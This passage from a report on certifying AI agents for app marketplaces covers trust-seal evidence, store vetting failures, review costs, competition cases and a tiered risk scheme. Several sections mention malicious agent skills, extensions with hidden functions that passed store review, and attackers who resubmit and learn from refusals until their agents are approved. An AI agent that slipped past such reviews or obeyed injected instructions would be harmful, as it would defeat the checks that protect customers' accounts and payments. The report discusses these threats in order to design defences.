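| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Websites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without one. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It was smaller, but still present, when he included only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

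Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. If a certifier checks very little, an untrustworthy site can easily get the seal, and it needs the seal more than a site that customers already trust. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. The share of its members that were untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge past members by their current behaviour.

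TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion when an earlier version appeared, saying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because a bad website can improve enough to earn a seal and still be worse than the average website that never applied. SiteAdvisor also tested things that TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict, such as the number of emails a site sends. That partly excuses TRUSTe, but visitors who took the seal as a general sign of honesty were still misled.

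BBBOnLine evaluated its applicants in more detail, and its members did better, but only three of them were untrustworthy, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, its members did slightly worse, though that difference wasn't significant either. The study is therefore good evidence that a lax certificate can attract untrustworthy applicants, but only weak evidence that stricter evaluation prevents this.

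### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The figures for the UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme are more encouraging. Companies get the basic certificate through a verified self-assessment of five groups of technical controls, and the "Plus" level adds independent testing. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) reports, based on 2022 data, that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy. A minister quoted by The Record said later data put the difference at 92%. NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, takes the figure as a sign that the scheme works.

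Comparing organisations with the same policy is sensible, but it doesn't account for the certified ones having chosen to apply. Fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024. Organisations that have used the scheme rate their concern about attacks at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among those that never had a certificate. The scheme's users also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. Pye Tait Consulting acknowledges that these users may have been more security-minded from the start.

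Selection alone could produce the whole 80% difference, even if certification has no effect. Suppose careful companies make 2 claims per 1,000 each year and careless ones make 12, whether or not they are certified. If only careful companies apply, and 80% of the uncertified companies are careless, the uncertified group makes 10 claims per 1,000 (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2). The certified group makes 2, which is 80% lower.

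The certificate probably makes some difference. Pye Tait cites a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues in which the scheme's controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. But that result applies to working controls, and a self-assessment can't guarantee that a company keeps them working.

Selection is less of a problem for the retailer, which wants to find a careful integrator. A certificate that mostly careful firms seek would help it do that, even if those firms learned nothing from getting certified. If a provider made the certificate compulsory, careless firms would get it too, and any reduction in losses would have to come from what the process made firms change.

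The survey also covers companies that use the certificate to manage risks from their suppliers, much as the retailer would. Only 8% had noticed fewer incidents since they started, 35% hadn't, and 57% found it too hard to say. Customers spent an average of 264 minutes checking an uncertified supplier, and estimated that the basic certificate saved them 58 minutes and Plus saved them 84. But customers who check less will also miss more problems when a certificate is wrong.

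### Harmful software that passed a store's review

Browser extensions, like agents, can act inside accounts where the user is already logged in. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) tracked 366,617 extensions that had been available in Google's Chrome extension store. By March 2024, 52% of them had left the store. Google had removed 79% of those, about 150,000 extensions, for breaking its rules.

Not all of these were malicious, since an extension can break a store's rules in minor ways, but the figure shows how much of the work Google did after listing. Koc and colleagues also note that many rule-breaking extensions resembled ones that a store had already vetted. Comparing new submissions with removed extensions should therefore catch some repeat violations.

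A more direct test is to submit harmful software on purpose. In *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025), researchers wrote extensions with hidden functions and got some of them past both Chrome's and Firefox's reviews. They tested too few to establish how often either store makes this mistake. A provider could measure its own store's error rate by having outsiders submit a few hundred harmful agents without telling the reviewers, and withdrawing any approved agents before customers can install them.

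Like apps for voice assistants, AI agents can change after a store approves them. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa, which found that vetting was weak and that some developers had changed the software on their own servers after approval.

### Documented and alleged audit failures

TRUSTe failed to detect a privacy violation by Gratis Internet even after users complained. It investigated the company in 2004 and cleared it. As Edelman recounts, New York's attorney general then uncovered through litigation that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite promising in its privacy policy not to.

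Delve is a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other compliance certificates. In *Delve*, an anonymous writer called deepdelver accuses it of giving customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and of using auditors who approved its reports without proper checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the claims and treats them as unproven. According to Inc., Delve disputes them and says its reports look alike because they follow standard industry templates. Several customers, including the AI coding company Lovable, have announced that they are moving to competitors, but a customer may leave to protect its reputation without knowing whether the accusations are true.

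Similar wording in two reports proves little, because honest auditors also use templates. Identical test results or meeting records for unrelated companies would be much harder to explain. The retailer can protect itself before the dispute ends by contacting the auditor named in the publisher's report, confirming that the auditor issued it, and asking to see the evidence for one important control, such as limits on who can access the server with the payment tokens.

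### An invented review of 10,000 agents

Suppose a store receives 10,000 agents and 5% are harmful. Its review catches 90% of the harmful agents and wrongly rejects 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Submitted | Approved | Refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Harmful** | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| **Sound** | 9,500 | 9,025 | 475 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 9,075 | 925 |

The review cut the share of harmful agents roughly ninefold, from 5% of those submitted to about 0.6% of those approved. But more than half of the refused agents are sound, so a refusal by itself is poor evidence against a publisher.

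Real scanners can also give false warnings. Kraishan checked 294 of his scanner's warnings about MCP connectors by hand and found that only 56% identified a real problem. For one type of flaw, which lets an outsider run commands, the figure was 17%.

The example assumes that publishers submit each agent only once. If they resubmit every refused agent, up to three attempts in all, with the same odds each time, nearly all the sound agents are approved. So are 27% of the harmful ones (1 − 0.9³), or about 136, which make up 1.4% of the approved agents.

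Attackers also learn from each refusal. A detailed refusal report that helps an honest publisher fix a fault can also show an attacker what to hide. If the review catches 90% of attackers on the first attempt, 70% on the second and 50% on the third, about 69% pass by the third attempt (1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5). The store then lists 343 harmful agents, or 3.5% of those approved, and most of the benefit of the review is lost.

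Identity checks and publishing limits would have slowed the ClawHub campaign, and they also make repeated attempts harder. A store can also keep a record of code it has refused. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports at least 1,184 malicious skills in that campaign from twelve accounts, one of which published 677.

The store could instead make its test stricter, but that has a price. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a certifier that measures an agent's risk with some random error. If the certifier wants to be confident in its verdict, it has to refuse some agents that meet the standard. The model's rule is:

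true risk ≤ limit − safety margin

The margin grows with the measurement error and with the confidence the certifier wants. Suppose the limit is 10 wrong refunds per 1,000, the test's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the certifier accepts only agents with at least a 95% chance of testing within the limit. The margin is then about 3.3, so an agent needs a true rate of 6.7 or less. An agent with a true rate of 8 would be refused even though it meets the limit. The paper recommends appeals and new tests for agents wrongly refused, and monitoring, liability and suspension for those wrongly approved. A longer test would also make both mistakes less common, because it reduces the measurement error.

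### When a certificate carries information

Edelman derives a simple condition from probability theory. A certificate should increase a customer's trust only if sound products are more likely to get it than harmful ones:

P(certified | sound) > P(certified | harmful)

The ratio of the first probability to the second measures how much information the certificate carries. A ratio of 1 means the certificate carries no information, and a ratio below 1 means it should be read as a warning about the product.

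| | Sound products certified | Harmful products certified | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TRUSTe's seal | 0.17% | 0.38% | 0.45 |
| Invented review, one attempt | 95% | 10% | 9.5 |
| Invented review, three attempts by attackers who learn | nearly 100% | 69% | 1.5 |

The test has to be one that harmful products usually fail. For agents, it must cover more than simulated attacks. The registry from Kumar and colleagues includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them did real harm. InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 prompt-injection cases, includes no failures of this kind. A tester of the refund agent should also simulate ordinary faults, such as a payment service that sends a refund but fails to confirm it, which might lead the agent to pay again. Reviewers should also look for more than bad intentions. Four in five of the skills that Pandey and colleagues rated most dangerous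 because of their access showed no sign of malice.

A certifier needs to be independent of the companies it judges. TRUSTe, which certified websites, charged members up to $7,999 a year, so it earned money only from sites it approved. A certifier could charge the same fee whether an agent passes or fails, though it would still want the publisher to come back the next year.

Customers also need to know what the certificate covers, so the certifier should state its verdict in the checkable form that Zhao proposes for claims about agents.

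Certified products need ongoing checks because they change, sometimes without any action by their publishers. Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample that rely on outside components, 99% use at least one without specifying an exact version. If the maker of that component releases a harmful update, the skill can start using it while keeping the same name.

Finally, the certifier must actually withdraw certificates. TRUSTe revoked two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onward required a member to change anything. Few withdrawals don't prove that a certifier is lax, because its members could be behaving well. Outsiders could check by investigating a random sample of complaints themselves.

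### A study that could settle the question

A marketplace with more applicants than it can certify at once could run a fair experiment by randomly choosing half of them for certification now and leaving the rest for a year later. All applicants would still have to pass the ordinary listing review, and the marketplace would remove any agent it found harmful.

Researchers would compare the two halves as originally assigned, including agents that failed certification. Since every publisher in both halves had applied, a difference in losses would show the effect of certification itself. Researchers could also follow publishers that never applied. If their agents had greater losses than the agents still waiting for certification, it would mean that careful publishers were more likely to apply, as may have happened with Cyber Essentials.

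The researchers should count losses the same way for every agent. Complaints would be a poor measure, because customers may watch an uncertified agent more closely. It would be better to compare agents' logs with payment records and report losses per 100,000 refunds, so that busy agents don't look worse. At the end of the study, a tester who didn't know which agents had certificates could send every agent the same emails containing prompt injections.

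A study comparing certified and uncertified agents would have to be large. If 2% of uncertified agents cause a serious loss each year and certification halves that rate, each group needs about 2,300 agents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If serious losses are a tenth as common, each group needs about 23,000. Several marketplaces could pool their data, or the researchers could measure something more common, such as refunds paid to the wrong card.

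## Costs to small builders, competition and requirements scaled to risk

A provider would need to know what certification costs and who pays for it, even if a large study found that it halves losses. A publisher with 200 customers can spread the cost of a review among them. That is much harder for a new firm with ten customers, and an integrator that builds a refund agent for one retailer can charge only that retailer.

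### What a review costs

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) noted that Apple charged app developers $99 a year and Google charged them a one-time $25. Google's yearly CASA assessment costs far more, up to about $5,400 at list prices.

Staff time usually costs a publisher more than the review fee. Suppose a full review requires $5,000 in fees and 250 hours of staff time at $80 an hour, or $25,000 in total. If each customer pays $500 a month, a publisher with 200 customers earns $1.2 million a year and spends about 2% of it on the review. A publisher with ten customers earns $60,000 a year and spends about 42% of it.

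Then there is the wait:

| Check | Published time |
|---|---|
| Microsoft marketplace test | First report within 24 working hours; sometimes several rounds |
| Google's CASA assessment | One to four weeks once the laboratory has everything it needs |
| Salesforce security review | Four to six weeks if the product passes at once; two to three more for a retest |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Four to ten weeks |
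| Microsoft 365 Certification | Up to 74 days for documents and evidence, with a possible 60-day extension |

These times come from the companies that run or sell the checks, or from a certified customer. Fixing the product can add to them. An established company can keep selling its old version while it waits. Two founders who each need $8,000 a month to live on would spend $24,000 during a six-week review, about as much as the review itself costs.

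A publisher may also have to redesign its product. Complying with Anthropic's ban on tools that mix reading and writing might take a programmer an afternoon, while moving an agent to a different cloud could take months.

Some publishers are refused a listing. Microsoft's marketplace policies discourage "simple utilities, offers with limited scope" and products that duplicate others in well-served areas. This keeps clutter out of the store but discourages competition, since a cheaper rival to an established refund agent is bound to duplicate it. The rule also fits badly with the principle of least privilege, under which an agent that only looks up deliveries is safer because its scope is limited.

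Eligibility rules can shut out newcomers before any review begins. To list a consulting service for Power Virtual Agents, a Microsoft tool for building chatbots, a firm needs either a partner designation or at least two customer deployments registered with Microsoft, and a skilled integrator looking for its first customer has neither.

The hardest cost to measure is the loss of agents that nobody builds because the review looks too expensive. The best-known attempt to measure this kind of loss is about phone apps.

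### Phone apps after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47%.

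The apps that disappeared had few users, with a combined market share of about 3%. The fall in new apps matters more, because developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will succeed, so higher costs also deter some that would have. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. Their main estimate assumes that the missing apps were a random selection, and it leaves out the value of better privacy.

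The study has no control group, because the law affected developers around the world. In the following year 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did between 38% and 50% of apps from developers in six distant countries.

The University of Oxford researchers offer another explanation. In December 2017, Google announced that it would require apps to support newer versions of Android. The researchers argue that Google then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. Its store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in March 2018, well before the law applied. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number of apps in its store hardly changed between the first and second quarters of 2018.

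This criticism makes it hard to attribute most of the disappearances to the law. It weakens the finding on new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues report that new releases on Apple's store also fell by about half. A clean-up at Google can't explain that drop, though something else may have affected both stores.

Janßen and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by surveying 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so it may understate the effect.

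The GDPR could cut an app's advertising revenue as well as raise its costs, whereas a trusted certificate might bring an agent more customers. Most apps in the study were free, while the refund agent's publisher charges $500 a month. An integrator with a signed contract also knows that somebody wants its agent. The comparison with the GDPR fits open directories of skills and connectors better, because anyone can publish there and nobody knows which entries will become popular. A 47% fall would be a poor forecast even there, but the study is a good reason to keep the first step into a directory cheap.

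### Opening a platform without giving up control

Boudreau (2010), in *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, studied handheld computers from 1990 to 2004 and distinguished between letting outsiders build for a platform and giving up control of the platform itself. Giving independent hardware makers more access sped up the development of new devices up to fivefold, depending on how much access they got and how the company arranged it.

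A provider could therefore admit thousands of integrators and still require payment limits and logs. But Boudreau counted new devices, and a fivefold increase in agents would be less valuable if many of them leaked customers' emails. An agent builder might also be able to empty customers' accounts by changing code on its server, which a handheld computer maker couldn't do. The study supports broad access more clearly than unconditional access.

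### When a hosting rule also sells cloud services

Some conditions help the provider's sales more than the customer's safety. An agent qualifies for Google Cloud's partner programme only if it runs on Google Cloud. Microsoft lets customers buy a publisher's online software in the Azure portal only if that software is "primarily platformed on Microsoft Azure". Publishers that host elsewhere can still list their product if it works with a Microsoft service and accepts Microsoft's business logins.

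The security case for hosting rules is reasonable. A provider that runs an agent can isolate it, restrict its connections, preserve its logs and shut down every copy within minutes. Salesforce couldn't do this for Drift, whose customers' tokens were in the publisher's AWS environment.

Hosting a product on Azure doesn't by itself provide these protections, because a publisher can rent an ordinary Azure server and leave its outgoing connections open. Microsoft's hosting rule doesn't require a managed runtime, and the company lists the rule under "value proposition and offer requirements" rather than security. The details also suggest a commercial purpose. If a product runs partly outside Azure, the part on Azure must be the one whose consumption grows fastest as customers use the product more. A security rule would cover the part that holds the payment tokens, even if that part uses little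 computing.

In competition law, tying means making customers take one product to get another. A publisher that runs its refund agent on AWS would have to build and maintain a second copy to reach buyers in the Azure portal, and perhaps a third to join Google's programme. A large company can afford this, but a small one will probably choose a single cloud, which makes it harder for its customers to leave that cloud later. Microsoft also forbids publishers from mentioning in a listing that their product is available in another cloud's store.

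Providers can fairly argue that they pay for the store and need some return. They could charge for it openly and keep that charge separate from safety requirements. When they justify a rule on safety grounds, they should accept the same control on infrastructure they don't run. An agent in OpenShell on the publisher's own server, with enforcement turned on and settings confirmed by an outsider, may be safer than one on a badly configured Azure machine. The provider's own agents should have to meet the same standard.

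### The WhatsApp cases

Competition authorities in Europe have intervened over agents' access to a platform. *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026) describes how Meta opened WhatsApp's business interface to companies of all sizes in May 2022. The AI assistant Luzia joined in 2023, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2024, and Perplexity in 2025. From November 2024 until mid-October 2025, they could answer users' questions without paying Meta for the messages.

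Meta then banned such assistants and later replaced the ban with fees. The European Commission ordered it to restore the earlier conditions, including the free messages, for up to three years while the investigation continues. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that technical pressures justified the exclusion and that paid access was a meaningful substitute. Schrepel points out that the Commission had never before set a price of zero in such an order, and that it did not say what fee would be lawful.

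The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened its own case on 9 December 2026, according to AP's *Meta faces a UK investigation into restrictions for third-party AI agents* (2026). Meta had launched its agent, Muse, for British WhatsApp users in November while moving to block several competitors. The authority may order Meta to admit other firms' agents while it investigates. Meta replied that people can reach AI products through app stores, websites and other channels, and that there was no reason to intervene.

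France's Autorité de la concurrence (2026) examined competition across the AI agents sector in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic control more than 84% of the sector, according to Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026). That share depends on how one defines the sector, and it doesn't prove that any of the three has treated an integrator unfairly.

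None of these authorities has ruled that a safety review is illegal, and the EU order is temporary, so Meta may still win the main case. But a provider that blocks a refund agent while selling its own will probably have to prove the risk. A high certification fee could also cause legal trouble, since the Commission's order treated Meta's fees as a continuing obstacle after the ban had ended.

### A model of certification as a right of access

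*Delegation Rights* offers an economic argument for limiting a platform's power to refuse agents. Its model has three parties: a user, the company that supplies the agent, and the platform where the user has an account. Each invests before they bargain over the gains.

Suppose a publisher spends $200,000 adapting its refund agent to one company's order system. That company can then block the agent or demand most of the profit. Economists call this hold-up, and a publisher that expects it will invest less. If users could connect any agent they liked, the publisher would have more reason to invest, but it would still ignore some of the harm its agent might do to other people.

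*Delegation Rights* proposes a rule between these two. The platform must admit an agent that meets a published risk standard, and may refuse one that doesn't. In the model, the agent's risk falls as its supplier invests more:

risk = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i)

Here i is the supplier's investment, ρ₀ is the risk without investment, and ρ₁ measures how well investment reduces it. If the highest permitted risk is K, the agent qualifies when i is at least (ρ₀/K − 1)/ρ₁. With the paper's main values, the best standard requires an investment of (0.15/0.0305 − 1)/2 ≈ 1.96.

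| | Platform may refuse any agent | User may connect any agent | Platform must admit certified agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supplier's investment (ideal: 1.89) | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.96 |
| Value lost compared with the ideal | 19.5% | 17.5% | 9.5% |

These results come from simulations using values the paper's two economists chose, not from measurements of a real market. Certification does best in 13 of the 14 versions they tried. In the main version, though, it beats both alternatives only when the standard is neither too loose nor too strict, within a band covering about 17% of the range they tested.

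Surprisingly little of the gain comes from safety: in an example modelled on online shopping, more productive investment adds $3.73 billion a year and lower risk adds only $0.05 billion. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that one kind of investment makes an agent both safer and more useful. That assumption probably holds for testing how the refund agent handles a failed payment, but not for filling in the same questionnaire for four stores, which makes the agent neither safer nor more useful.

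The table also shows that protection from refusal does little by itself. Giving users full control raises the supplier's investment only from 1.01 to 1.08. Investment rises to 1.96 because the standard requires it. *Delegation Rights* acknowledges that suppliers may not find this level worthwhile and suggests subsidies, lower access fees or credits against liability, which somebody would have to pay for.

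The exact percentages deserve little weight, because some of the paper's figures don't follow from its own formulas. Under those formulas, the investments listed for the certified case give an output of about 13.1, but the paper reports 11.5.

The practical advice in *Delegation Rights* doesn't depend on those numbers. A certificate should cover a specific task, so that permission to compare products doesn't include buying them, and permission to summarise messages doesn't include sending them. The paper would let a platform review low-risk agents, since it knows its own systems best, but favours independent certifiers under public oversight where the platform sells a competing agent.

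### A scheme with three tiers

The scheme below sorts agents by the damage they could do. It combines the advice on specific tasks with the controls from earlier sections and doesn't describe any provider's current policy.

| | Reads only | Makes changes that can be undone | Takes costly or irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Looks up a delivery | Puts an order on hold | Pays a refund |
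| **Permissions** | Credentials that can't change anything | Narrow write access, with a way to undo each change | A limit per action and per day; approval above it |
| **Logging** | Which records it opened | Each change and the earlier value | The full minimum record, checked against an independent one |
| **Testing** | Automatic scan | Automatic injection tests after each change of model or prompt | The same tests plus ordinary faults, with an outside tester |
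| **Hosting** | Anywhere, with outgoing connections restricted | Anywhere, if changes pass through a gateway | A managed runtime, or an equivalent one that an outsider has checked |
| **Target for a decision** | One day | One week | Four weeks |

The first tier still restricts outgoing connections, because an agent that can only read data can leak it. Emails need an exception, since they can't be unsent and a strict reading of the tiers would therefore put every customer-service agent in the top tier. An agent that can reply only to the customer in question, and only about their order, could reasonably stay in the middle tier.

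Koch and Wellbrock describe three kinds of agent that help classify the refund agent. A "read-first" agent searches and drafts but can't write to other systems. A "prepare-and-approve" agent prepares a record or message for a person to confirm. A "standard-case" agent handles narrow, routine cases alone and passes on everything unusual. Koch and Wellbrock consider autonomous high-value payments an unsuitable starting point for a smaller company.

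The integrator could begin with an agent that prepares refunds but has no payment token, so an employee would make each payment in a separate system. This version belongs in the middle tier, so the retailer could have it within a week or so. Once the agent can pay up to $200 by itself, it moves to the top tier. The retailer could then compare hundreds of the agent's earlier proposed refunds with what employees decided, which would provide useful evidence.

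Requirements should also depend on the size of the possible loss. If the retailer pays 400 refunds a day averaging $50, the agent needs a daily limit of more than $20,000 to handle them all. At a publisher with 200 such customers, an attacker could steal over $4 million in a day. A new publisher with ten customers and a daily limit of $1,000 each could lose at most $10,000 a day, even if its code were just as weak, provided the payment services enforce those limits. The same requirements would be too lax for the first publisher or too harsh for the second.

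### Lower costs for new firms

A provider could therefore offer new publishers a limited launch, which regulators often call a sandbox (unrelated to the isolated computing environments of the same name). The publisher with ten customers could enter the top tier after automatic tests alone, as long as it kept the $1,000 limits and told its customers about the trial. It would need the full review to add customers or raise the limits, but by then it would have some revenue to pay for the review. The provider should set a deadline, or some firms would stay in the trial forever by opening a new company for every ten customers.

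Shared tests would save every publisher from writing its own. Providers could release most of their injected emails, simulated payment failures and test accounts for free, and keep the rest for the review. This would help small firms most, since large firms can already hire specialists.

Mutual recognition could reduce the work even further. Suppose each of four stores requires 250 hours of work, 200 of which go into evidence that all four require. A publisher that repeats all the work for each store needs 1,000 hours. If the stores accepted each other's findings on the shared evidence, it would need 400 (200 + 4 × 50). Microsoft and Google already accept some outside audits as evidence, so mutual recognition is plausible.

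Publishers may all go to the most lenient certifier. Each store should therefore check that a certificate covers the same version, tools and tasks as the agent being submitted, and should repeat a few tests at random. If agents approved by one certifier keep failing, stores can stop accepting its certificates. Evidence that independent reviewers can check would also help keep certificates from becoming the proprietary badges that Bouzoukas warns about.

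Fees could depend on revenue. At 0.5% a year, the publisher earning $60,000 would pay $300 and the one earning $1.2 million would pay $6,000. The first retest could be free, with each later one costing more. This would spare honest beginners and make it more expensive for attackers to resubmit until something gets through. Microsoft already pays for some penetration tests, which shows that a provider can cover some of the cost when it wants more firms to take part.

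A publisher also needs a quick way to appeal a refusal, just as it does for a suspension. If the provider sells a competing agent, an outsider should decide the appeal. If providers published how many refusals are overturned, small firms could better judge whether an appeal is worth their time.

### Understated risks and unreviewed channels

A tiered scheme gives publishers a reason to understate their agents' risk. The refund agent's publisher might describe a payment as reversible because the retailer can ask for the money back. It might also split the agent in two, so that one part reads emails and the other pays whatever the first part requests.

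The provider can avoid much of this by enforcing the tiers technically. An agent in the reading tier would get only read-only credentials, so the publisher would gain nothing from a false declaration. If two agents pass work to each other, the provider should assess their combined access. These limits are less effective when the publisher holds a payment token on its own server, where the provider can't see it. The publisher should then have to declare every outside account the agent can use, and should lose its place in the store if the declaration is false.

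Builders may also leave for channels that nobody reviews, such as custom connectors. Whether the review still helps depends on how many leave. Suppose that, without a review, 2% of 1,000 agents cause a serious loss each year, for a total of 20 losses. A review halves the rate among the agents it covers, but the rate among agents that leave is 5%, because nobody checks their publishers or can shut them down quickly. If 100 agents leave, the total falls to 14 (900 × 1% + 100 × 5%). If 250 leave, the total is 20 again, and if more leave, customers are worse off than with no review.

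The easiest way to keep builders in the review program is to make the reviewed route faster than the unreviewed one. Deciding on read-only agents within one day might achieve this. Providers can also restrict what unreviewed tools do by default. For example, an assistant could let a custom connector read data immediately but require approval from the company's administrator before the connector changes anything. The payment service is better placed to limit agents that avoid the platform completely. It could give every new token a low daily cap, wherever the agent runs, until the retailer raises it.
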